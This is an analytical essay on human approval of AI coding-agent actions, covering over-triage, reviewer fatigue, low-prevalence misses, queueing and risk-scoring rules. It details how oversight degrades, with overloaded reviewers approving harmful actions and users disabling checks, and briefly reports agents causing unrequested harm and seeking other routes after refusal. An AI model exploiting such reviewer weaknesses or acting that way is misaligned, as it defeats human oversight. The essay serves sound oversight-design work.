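Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point severity scale, 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested.

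Both rates are percentages of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose there are 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto-mode sessions, and 63 of each contain serious unrequested harm, all of which the safety systems flag. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions in total, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally safe. If they in fact flagged a smaller share of auto-mode sessions than of manual ones, the published gap would understate the advantage of auto mode. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

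Users also chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for risky tasks. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands.

### Why an approval rate is not an over-triage rate

Users approve harmful actions as well as harmless ones, and they reject harmless actions that they don't want, so the 97% approval rate does not mean that 97% of the prompts were unnecessary. The approval rate puts a limit on how much over-triage there could be only if we also know how often reviewers catch harmful actions.

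Let a be the approval rate and c the share of harmful actions that reviewers reject. The harmful actions they reject can't outnumber all their rejections, so the harmful share of prompts is at most

(1 − a) ÷ c

Everything else is over-triage, measured as a share of prompts. With a at 97%, the limits are as follows.

| Share of harmful actions that reviewers reject | Harmful share of prompts | Over-triage |
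|---|---|---|
| 100% | at most 3% | at least 97% |
| 50% | at most 6% | at least 94% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | at most 22% | at least 78% |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | at most 60% | at least 40% |
| 3% | at most 100% | no lower limit |

Over-triage could be close to 100% in every row. Harmful actions are probably rare in everyday coding, so the true over-triage rate may well be above 97%, but the approval rate alone can't establish this. The last two rows show that when people approve almost everything, a high approval rate is weak evidence that the actions were harmless.

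However accurate the reviewers were, at most 3% of prompts led a user to stop a harmful action, so users answered at least 33 prompts for each harmful action stopped. The figures exclude actions that ran without a prompt because of an allow-rule or a bypass.

### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospitals have had the same problem for longer. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override the warning. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

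Override rates have stayed high. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. On hospital wards, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an override rate of 92% across 7,098 alerts.

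In medicine, unlike in the data on Claude Code, experts have judged whether individual overrides were justified. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts about drug interactions. Experts checked 496 of the overrides and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Counting every override as a false alarm would wrongly include the other third, which put patients at risk. The checked overrides came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the proportion may differ for other clinicians.

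An alert can also be useful even if it is overridden. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may dismiss a warning and still act on it later, for example by stopping one of the drugs or ordering an ECG. Similarly, a developer might approve a file edit and check the result afterwards.

### Missing what is rarely there

Visual search research isolates the effect of rarity better, because experimenters control how often a target appears. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later research that found this "low-prevalence effect" in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual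 differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items could have been harder to recognise for other reasons. A study of breast-cancer screening avoids that problem by showing expert readers the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 30% of these cancers when they were scattered through ordinary clinical work and 12% when cancers were common.

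Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually find a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they need stronger evidence before reporting one. They also stop searching sooner.

People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to change. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to fix it, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was giving people short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback, which also raised false alarms. Rewards reduce the effect too, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that how often a target appeared influenced people more than its reward did. Real consequences would therefore probably improve on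 the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment without removing the effect of rarity.

Approving a command differs from searching an X-ray because the command is in plain view, but in both tasks one answer is almost always correct. These findings suggest that when a maximum rule lowers precision, reviewers will also miss more of the harmful actions that reach them.

### Fatigue, expectation or missing information?

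People might approve harmful actions because they are tired, because they have learned that the actions they review are nearly always harmless, or because the prompt doesn't contain what they need to judge the action. Each cause has a different remedy.

Fatigue is the usual explanation for why reviewers approve dangerous actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, which is consistent with fatigue. But testers approved about 83% of these commands even early in a session, so long sessions can't explain most of the misses.

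Evidence from clinics also counts against a simple version of fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians over three and a half years. Those who saw more patients were no less likely to accept the software's reminders about recommended care, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no general decline over time. What mattered was how many reminders arrived at once and how many were repeats:

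- Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any of them.
- Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders went with a 10% lower likelihood.

Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians without changing anyone's alerts, so other differences between the clinicians may have contributed to the results. They also measured whether clinicians accepted reminders, but not whether they were right to accept them.

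Even a well-rested person can learn that prompts are usually harmless. If 2% of prompts are dangerous, someone who approves all of them without reading is right 98% of the time. The best evidence on this from work with agents is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Its 36 participants were each given six programming tasks with a coding agent, whose code was correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

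Participants dealt with 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to restore their trust. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because it would hardly disappear after a failure and return one task later. Fatigue also can't explain why participants did better in the second half of the session (51%) than in the first (28%). By then they had seen how their earlier solutions had performed, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

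The timing result is uncertain, however. The 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty. Across all the hidden defects, participants were about as successful before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after it (40%).

Fatigue and expectation can also reinforce each other. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, which may be more likely when there is seldom anything to find. The distinction between fatigue and expectation still matters in system design. Removing half the prompts at random would reduce fatigue, but the same share of the remaining prompts would be harmless, so reviewers would have no reason to change what they expect. To change reviewers' expectations, a designer has to remove harmless prompts in particular.

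Approval prompts can also leave out information that even a rested and suspicious reviewer would need. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same command in two projects, but its effects depend on what each project contains. Automatic approvers that relied on the command's text blocked both dangerous commands and identical harmless ones, and a person who sees only the text has no better way to tell them apart. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports of uninformative prompts, including one prompt that requested permission to run a setup script without showing what the script did.

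Information may help when it gives people something concrete to check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. This doesn't show that seeing the changes made them careful, because developers who were already careful may be more likely to inspect changes.

People can do much better under easier conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, although they too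 had nothing real at stake. Most approved one of the seven, an arguably helpful call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, they blocked 68%.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. But there were only 18 prompts, and 39% were for actions the reviewer was supposed to block, so participants had little time to tire and no reason to expect every request to be harmless. Comparing the two experiments therefore can't show which cause matters most. Missing information probably explains little of Anthropic's result, since the commands were clearly dangerous, provided the testers could read them. It probably matters more for actions like deleting the thirty old branches, where the reviewer needs to know whether anyone has another copy and can't learn this from the command or a "high" risk level.

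## When does escalating more actions let more harm through?

A stricter rule sends more of the harmful actions to a reviewer. It also sends more requests overall, a smaller share of them harmful, and people may review such requests less accurately. If the loss in accuracy outweighs the gain from flagging more harmful actions, the stricter rule lets more harm through.

### The break-even point

Suppose a system flags a share d of harmful actions and sends everything it flags to a human reviewer, who rejects a share c of the harmful actions they see. The two together stop d × c of all harmful actions. If the system flags 95% of harmful actions and the reviewer rejects 80% of those, they stop 76%.

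Now suppose a stricter rule raises d from d₁ to d₂, while the reviewer's accuracy falls from c₁ to c₂. The stricter rule stops less harm if d₂c₂ is smaller than d₁c₁, which is the same as

1 − c₂ ÷ c₁ > 1 − d₁ ÷ d₂

The left side is the relative fall in reviewer accuracy, and the right side is the increase in the flagging rate as a share of the new rate.

On AgentTrust's 630 scenarios, adding the model judge raised the share of dangerous actions flagged from 93.6% to 99.7%. If every flag goes to a person, a relative fall of about 6% in reviewer accuracy cancels that gain. For a reviewer who starts at 90%, that means falling to 84.5%. For one who starts at 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, it means falling to 12.8%.

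The threshold is low because the judge sends the reviewer few additional harmful actions, while a loss of accuracy affects all the harmful actions the reviewer already receives. With 10 harmful actions in 10,000, the judge flags 0.6 more on average. If the reviewer's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the reviewer stops about 0.5 more harmful actions from the additional 0.6, but lets through 0.9 more from the other 9.4.

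This calculation counts all harmful actions equally. If the newly flagged ones did ten times as much damage on average as those the rules already flag, reviewer accuracy could fall by almost 40% before the judge increased the total damage. The threshold would also be higher in practice because AgentTrust blocks some actions outright, regardless of reviewer accuracy.

### When reviewers run out of time

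Suppose the 10,000 actions in the earlier AgentTrust example, 10 of them harmful, all take place in one day. The rules alone would flag 219 actions for review, and the rules with the judge would flag 490. Assume that reviewers reject 90% of the harmful actions they examine properly, and that when time runs out they approve the remaining flagged actions unread. They can't tell in advance which flagged actions are harmful.

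| Flags reviewers can examine in a day | Harmful actions stopped, rules alone | Harmful actions stopped, rules and judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 18% |
| 200 | 77% | 37% |
| 300 | 84% | 55% |
| 460 | 84% | 84% |
| 500 | 84% | 90% |

The judge helps only if reviewers can examine more than about 460 flags a day. If they can examine fewer than 219, they can't review every flag under either rule, and the number of harmful actions they examine is their capacity multiplied by the precision of the flags. Since the judge halves precision, it also halves the number of harmful actions they stop. More sensitive triage had the same effect in the mass-casualty example when the hospital had room for only 15 patients.

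*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes this limit for patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. When it does, reviewers skip some items or examine each less thoroughly, and they detect a smaller share of errors. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the growth rate is an example, not a forecast for agents.

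### Does accuracy fall as the workload rises?

Real reviewers may skim every flag instead of reading some and ignoring the rest. Patent examiners offer a good test of how having less time affects review, because each promotion cuts the hours they may spend on an application by roughly 10% to 15%, according to *Wasserman responses to questions for the record*, a set of written answers to the US Senate. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they then scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Promotion also comes with experience, so the lost time may not explain the whole change.

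Evidence from agent work is less clear. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

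The median time from proposal to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a growing backlog. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits these changes best. But they didn't measure code quality, and if the agents' code improved, more approvals and fewer comments could be the right response. Their data don't show whether reviewers missed more defects.

A higher workload might improve reviewers' accuracy at first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts whose accuracy rises as they warm up and falls as they tire. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then declines towards 50%. On that curve, a reviewer with very few cases would do better with a few more. Zhang and colleagues based the curve's shape on psychological research and did not measure it in people who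 approve agent actions.

### Turan's simulation

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applied a simpler fatigue curve to agent actions. Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The simulated system escalated every action whose score reached a threshold, so a lower threshold meant more escalations.

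The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. At review number n, it is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches falls to half by the 50th review and is a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan tried every threshold and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the system never escalated them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

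| Reviewer capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through 57% of dangerous actions, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate. The difference is about 12 of the 83 actions that Turan counts as dangerous. Each additional harmless action gives the reviewer one more review to do before any later dangerous action, so the reviewer is more tired when the dangerous one arrives.

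Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data from human reviewers. If reviewers' reliability never fell, escalating everything would always be best in this simulation. The results therefore show what would happen if reviewers tired this way, but are not evidence that they do. Turan states this limitation and proposes a human study to measure the curve.

The percentages also depend on the choice of actions and their order. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125, the simulated reviewer would let just over half of them through at full escalation. The reported 57% suggests more of them came late, when the reviewer was tired. The 83 dangerous actions include the 52 that need approval, such as discarding work that exists nowhere else. A careful reviewer might rightly approve some of these, but the simulation counts every approval as a failure.

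Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study are dangerous, but almost all of an agent's everyday actions may be harmless. Applying the same curve to the AgentTrust example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If one reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviewed all the day's flags, and the harmful ones were spread evenly, the system would stop 34% of harmful actions with the rules alone and 27% with the judge.

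Even the labels are open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic role called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. The measured amount of danger let through can therefore depend heavily on whose labels a test uses, though disagreement among model personas doesn't establish how much human reviewers would disagree.

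### Waiting time near full load

Flags also have to wait for a reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI output. For a single reviewer who takes requests in order, and requests that arrive at random, it is

average wait = s × b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 + v) ÷ 2

Here s is the average review time, b is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews, and v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average).

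Suppose reviews take two minutes on average, so the reviewer can finish at most 30 an hour. If review times follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption under which most are short and a few are long, v is 1.

| Escalations per hour | Reviewer's time taken up | Average wait | Requests that wait over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes | under 0.1% |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 4% |
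| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes | 20% |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes | 59% |

Increasing escalations by 7%, from 27 to 29 an hour, more than triples the average wait. At 30 or more, the queue keeps growing. AgentTrust's judge more than doubles the number of flags, so a reviewer who spent 40% of the day on flags from the rules alone would spend 89% of it on the combined flags. The average wait would rise from just over one minute to about 17 minutes. A reviewer who already spent more than 45% of the day on the rules' flags could not keep up.

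Waits are longer when a few reviews take much longer than the rest, which is likely when most flags are false alarms. If 95% of flags take one minute to dismiss and the other 5% take 21 minutes to investigate, the average review still takes two minutes. But v rises to 4.75, and with 27 escalations an hour, the average wait grows from 18 minutes to 52.

If holds expire after 30 minutes and the actions then run, up to a fifth of the requests in the third row would go unreviewed. The true share would be somewhat lower, because expired requests leave the queue, which shortens the wait for the others.

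A queue can also make reviewers less accurate. Using a mathematical model of rational reviewers, Bartolucci and Vivo show that when attention is scarce, a reviewer who weighs errors against delay will check fewer outputs and spend less time even on those that look risky. They did not test this on people. Rejections may also add to the load. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents look for another way to do the task after a user refuses permission, and the alternative may need its own review.

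### Users who switch the checks off

People who find the prompts too frequent can often turn them off, as many Claude Code users have done. They then lose the protection of both the stricter rule and the older, looser one.

Let q be the share of harmful actions that agents propose while the checks are on. The system then stops a share q × d × c. In the AgentTrust example, a relative fall of 6.1% in q cancels the judge's contribution, even if reviewers stay as accurate. If instead q falls by 3% and c by 4%, their product falls by 6.9%, so the judge lets more harm through than it prevents.

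When users switch off prompts, q falls by the share of harmful actions their agents propose, which may be larger than their share of all users. People who run agents all day see the most prompts and have the strongest reason to switch them off. If 2% of users did so but their agents proposed 10% of the harmful actions, q would fall by 10%.

Hospital staff have reacted similarly to monitors that alert them to changes in patients' vital signs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on these devices, covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. The review doesn't report how many patients came to harm as a result.

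Users who switch off prompts may still supervise the agent. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced Claude Code users auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often. If those interruptions stop some harmful actions, the loss from switching off prompts is smaller than the formula implies.

### Crying wolf in money-laundering law

Investigators can learn less from more reports, even if they never tire. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, showed this with a model of a bank that reports suspicious transfers to the government. The bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is money laundering, and then decides whether to report it. From a report, the government learns only that the bank finds the transfer suspicious, not how strong the signal was. The government fines the bank for failing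 to report a transfer that it later prosecutes, but not for needless reports.

The size of the fine determines what the bank does:

- *Low fines.* The bank saves the cost of monitoring and reports nothing.
- *Moderate fines.* The bank monitors transfers and reports only the suspicious ones. This is possible only if reporting costs enough, compared with monitoring, to discourage needless reports.
- *High fines.* The bank reports everything, because even a transfer that looks innocent carries some risk of a fine.

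Investigators can uncover less money laundering when a bank reports every transfer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's monitoring correctly classifies 80% of those and 80% of the legitimate ones. If the bank reports only suspicious transfers, it reports 260, of which 80 are laundering. If investigators concentrate on these and have a 62% chance of finding out whether a reported transfer is laundering, but a 5% chance for an unreported one, they uncover about 50 cases. If the bank reports all 1,000, the same total effort gives them a 20% chance for each transfer, and they uncover only 20 cases, as many as they would with no reports at all.

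Takáts compared the model's predictions with American data. Fines rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more and more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The Treasury's financial-crime unit complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious. But prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons, and a few years of national totals aren't enough to separate the causes.

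Later research in Italy is more mixed and suggests that pressure to report more doesn't always make reports less useful. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after inspections and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied the years after Italy asked banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They concluded that false reports had probably increased but that banks missed less money laundering, though they inferred the second finding from a model.

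The designer of a checking layer may face the same incentive as the bank if the designer is blamed for missed attacks but not for needless escalations. Under the maximum rule, the reviewer also learns as little about the strength of the evidence from a "high" level as the government learns from the bank's report. Takáts recommends lower fines or a fee for each report, to give the bank less reason to file reports that make the others less informative. For agents, the equivalent would be to count false alarms against the team that writes the rules.

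### When more escalation still helps

A stricter rule can still stop more harm in several situations:

- *Reviewers have time to spare.* They must be able to handle the larger number of flags without hurrying, including at the busiest times of day.
- *The new flags are better than the old ones.* If reviewers already have more flags than they can examine, new flags help only if a larger share of them are harmful. The judge's additional flags fail this test, with about 0.2% harmful compared with 4% for the rules.
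- *Different people review the new flags.* The original reviewers then have no more work than before, so the additional catches come at the cost of extra staff and delay.
- *Accuracy has no further to fall.* If reviewers catch 5% of harmful actions however many flags they get, the judge raises the share stopped from 4.7% to 5.0%. The gain is real but tiny, and making reviewers more accurate would achieve far more.
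- *The new flags cover much greater harm.* One prevented disaster can outweigh many smaller harms that a busier reviewer lets through.

The first three also require that users keep the checks on and that holds do not expire into approval.

### What operators would have to measure

Operators can use their logs to measure waiting times and count escalations, expired holds and sessions without checks. Reviewer accuracy is harder to measure because nobody knows how many harmful actions a reviewer has approved. The number of rejections is a poor guide because it can stay the same while harm increases, if the system escalates more harmful actions and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

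*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and recording how many the reviewer catches. To find the effect of a stricter rule, an operator would have to randomly assign reviewers to different workloads. Some groups should differ only in the number of flagged actions, and others only in the share of flagged actions that are harmful. Otherwise the test couldn't separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of expecting every request to be harmless.

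Such a test would need many planted actions, because even a small fall in accuracy can cancel the gain. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 84.5% at the 5% significance level, an operator would need about 580 planted actions under each rule. If one in every hundred prompts were planted, that would take about 58,000 prompts per rule. For reviewers who start at 13.6%, the break-even fall is less than one percentage point, and the test would need about 26,000 planted actions under each rule. Detecting a much larger fall would take far fewer.

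Planting also makes harmful actions more common, which may make reviewers more alert. One planted action for every hundred real prompts raises the harmful share from about 4% to 5% under AgentTrust's rules alone, but from about 2% to 3% with the judge. The relative increase is larger with the judge, so the test could make the stricter rule look better than it would be in normal use.

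## When is the maximum rule the right choice?

The maximum rule can overload reviewers, but it also prevents low scores from outweighing one serious warning. Whether that protection justifies the added workload depends on how precise the checks are, how severe the possible harm is, and whether each flag uses scarce reviewing time.

### Harms that low scores cannot offset

Deleting the only copy of a file isn't any safer when it affects just one system, but averaging the scores would make it look safer because each low score pulls the result down. Liu and colleagues gave ARC a maximum rule for this reason. On their twelve-dimension sheet, an agent that scores 3 on one dimension and 1 on the rest averages 1.17, well below their 1.5 cut-off between low and medium. With 1s on the rest, it would need a 3 on three dimensions to reach 1.5, and on nine to reach 2.5, the cut-off for "high" in the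 branch-deletion example.

This is a good argument against averaging, but estimating expected harm solves the same problem. Expected harm is the probability that an action does damage, multiplied by the size of the damage. The table compares the methods on three invented actions, with scores for reversibility, reach and data sensitivity in that order.

| Action | Scores | Average | Maximum | Probability × loss | Expected harm |
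|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of a year's measurements | 3, 1, 1 | 1.67 | 3 | 2% × $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Delete thirty old branches | 3, 1, 1 | 1.67 | 3 | 2% × $500 | $10 |
| Update a shared staff directory | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 | 2 | 5% × $200 | $10 |

The average is the same for all three actions. The maximum is higher for the two deletions than for the directory update, but it is the same for deleting the old branches as for deleting the measurements. Only expected harm ranks deleting the measurements above both other actions. That deletion's small reach doesn't lower its expected harm, because losing the measurements costs $500,000 however few systems are involved.

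Calculating expected harm requires actual probabilities and losses. Multiplying two ratings from 1 to 3 is no substitute, because an unlikely disaster (1 × 3) scores the same as a likely nuisance (3 × 1). A designer with only rough ratings therefore has more reason to use the maximum rule than one who has measured rates and losses.

Another option is to let a single dimension set a minimum risk level. In the guide Yang used to label AgentTrust's 300 scenarios, an action rates at least "high" if nobody can undo it without outside help, such as a backup. Wide reach or access to credentials can then raise the rating further. But irreversibility matters only if the thing lost is valuable, so the guide, read literally, rates some actions too high. For example, restoring a deleted folder of software packages means downloading them again from an outside server, yet Yang's benchmark sensibly labels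 that deletion as safe.

The case against averaging also depends on the worst score being correct. *Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* describes a rule similar to the maximum rule in the European Union's water law. Under this "one-out, all-out" rule, the lowest-rated biological element determines the status of a whole body of water. Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues (2015) report that critics call the rule unreasonably conservative and too sensitive to uncertainty. They tested several alternatives, including one that keeps the rule but leaves out one element.

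### When a miss costs far more than a review

Suppose that letting a harmful action run is 50 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one. Running an action with a 2% chance of being harmful is then as bad, on average, as a needless review (2% × 50 = 1), so anything riskier should go to a reviewer. If letting a harmful action run is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and reviewers should see even some actions that are almost certainly harmless.

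Turan used a cost ratio of 50 to 1 for the worst actions and 5 to 1 for those that only needed approval. On the 125 test actions, the lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything. Letting all 125 run would cost 1,810 units in Turan's table, and escalating them all would cost 73. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change this result. The result also depends on the mix of test actions, two-thirds of which are dangerous.

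The next table uses the everyday traffic from the AgentTrust example, with 10 harmful actions in 10,000. Costs are rounded, and one unit is the cost of one needless review. The first two columns assume that reviewers examine every flag and stop every harmful action they see. In the last column, reviewers can examine only 200 flags. They stop 90% of the harmful actions among those and approve the other flagged actions unread.

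| Policy | 50 to 1, no limit on reviews | 1,000 to 1, no limit on reviews | 1,000 to 1, 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything run | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Escalate what the rules flag | 240 | 850 | 2,500 |
| Escalate what the rules or the judge flag | 480 | 510 | 6,500 |
| Escalate everything | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, escalating everything is 20 times as bad as having no checks. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the two are equally bad, because there are about 1,000 harmless actions for each harmful one. The ratio must be much higher for escalating everything to beat a good checker. Compared with the rules and judge together, escalating everything would prevent about 0.03 more misses but cause roughly 9,500 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 300,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

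A high ratio justifies adding the judge if reviewers can keep up. The judge raises 440 extra false alarms per extra catch, which is too many at 50 to 1 but well worth it at 1,000 to 1. But with only 200 reviews available, adding the judge raises the total cost from 2,500 to 6,500. A higher ratio makes the judge an even worse choice in that case, because the overloaded system lets more harmful actions through and each one adds more to the total. Similarly, in Turan's simulation, where the reviewer tires, escalating everything is worse than escalating less.

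The ratio also varies by action. If a review takes a dollar's worth of time, the ratio is 500,000 to 1 for the year's measurements but only 500 to 1 for the old branches. An extreme ratio can justify reviewing nearly every action that might destroy irreplaceable data, but it doesn't justify reviewing nearly everything an agent does.

### When nobody knows the probability

An operator may have no reliable estimate of how often a new tool or a new kind of attack will do harm. Decision theorists call this Knightian uncertainty and distinguish it from risk, where the probabilities are known. One rule for such cases is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If running an action could wipe a database and holding it could only cause a delay, an operator following maximin would hold it. The maximum rule also disregards everything except the worst case, although it compares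 the scores of one action rather than different options.

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin for choosing the basic principles of a just society. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions under which Rawls thought it reasonable:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The person choosing cares little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees.
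- The other options could lead to outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, bases a case for precaution on these conditions. In one example, the first option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the probabilities are unknown, it makes sense to give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that only realistic threats should count.

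Wiping a customer database with an untested tool can meet all three conditions if the job can wait. Deleting the old branches fails the third condition because the loss would be tolerable, and closing a security hole fails the second because waiting gives up something important.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi makes the standard objection to maximin. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible answers, but only when maximising expected benefit would do about as well.

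Travellers know that crashes are rare, so the flight example is a weaker objection to the rule when probabilities are unknown. Some economists deny that such uncertainty exists, because people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein replies that the choices of two pet Labradors also imply probabilities, yet the dogs still face uncertainty. But he accepts that pure uncertainty is rare and that regulators can often give at least a range of probabilities.

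An operator can often decide whether an action needs review from only a range for its probability of harm. Suppose the operator knows only that between 0.01% and 1% of actions of some kind are harmful. At 50 to 1, the threshold of 2% is above the whole range, so the actions should run. At 20,000 to 1, the threshold of 0.005% is below it, so they should go to a reviewer. The operator needs a rule for unknown probabilities only when the threshold falls inside the range, as it does at 1,000 to 1. Operators can also narrow the range by counting outcomes, because agents repeat many actions thousands of times.

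Even where probabilities are unknown, maximin can use up resources needed elsewhere. Sunstein describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious harms, some of them 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left to prevent the likely harms. Similarly, reviewers who spend the day on conceivable disasters may have no time left for likely harms. Holding an action for review can also have a terrible worst case, if the extra work leads a tired reviewer to approve a different action that wipes a database. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer holding.

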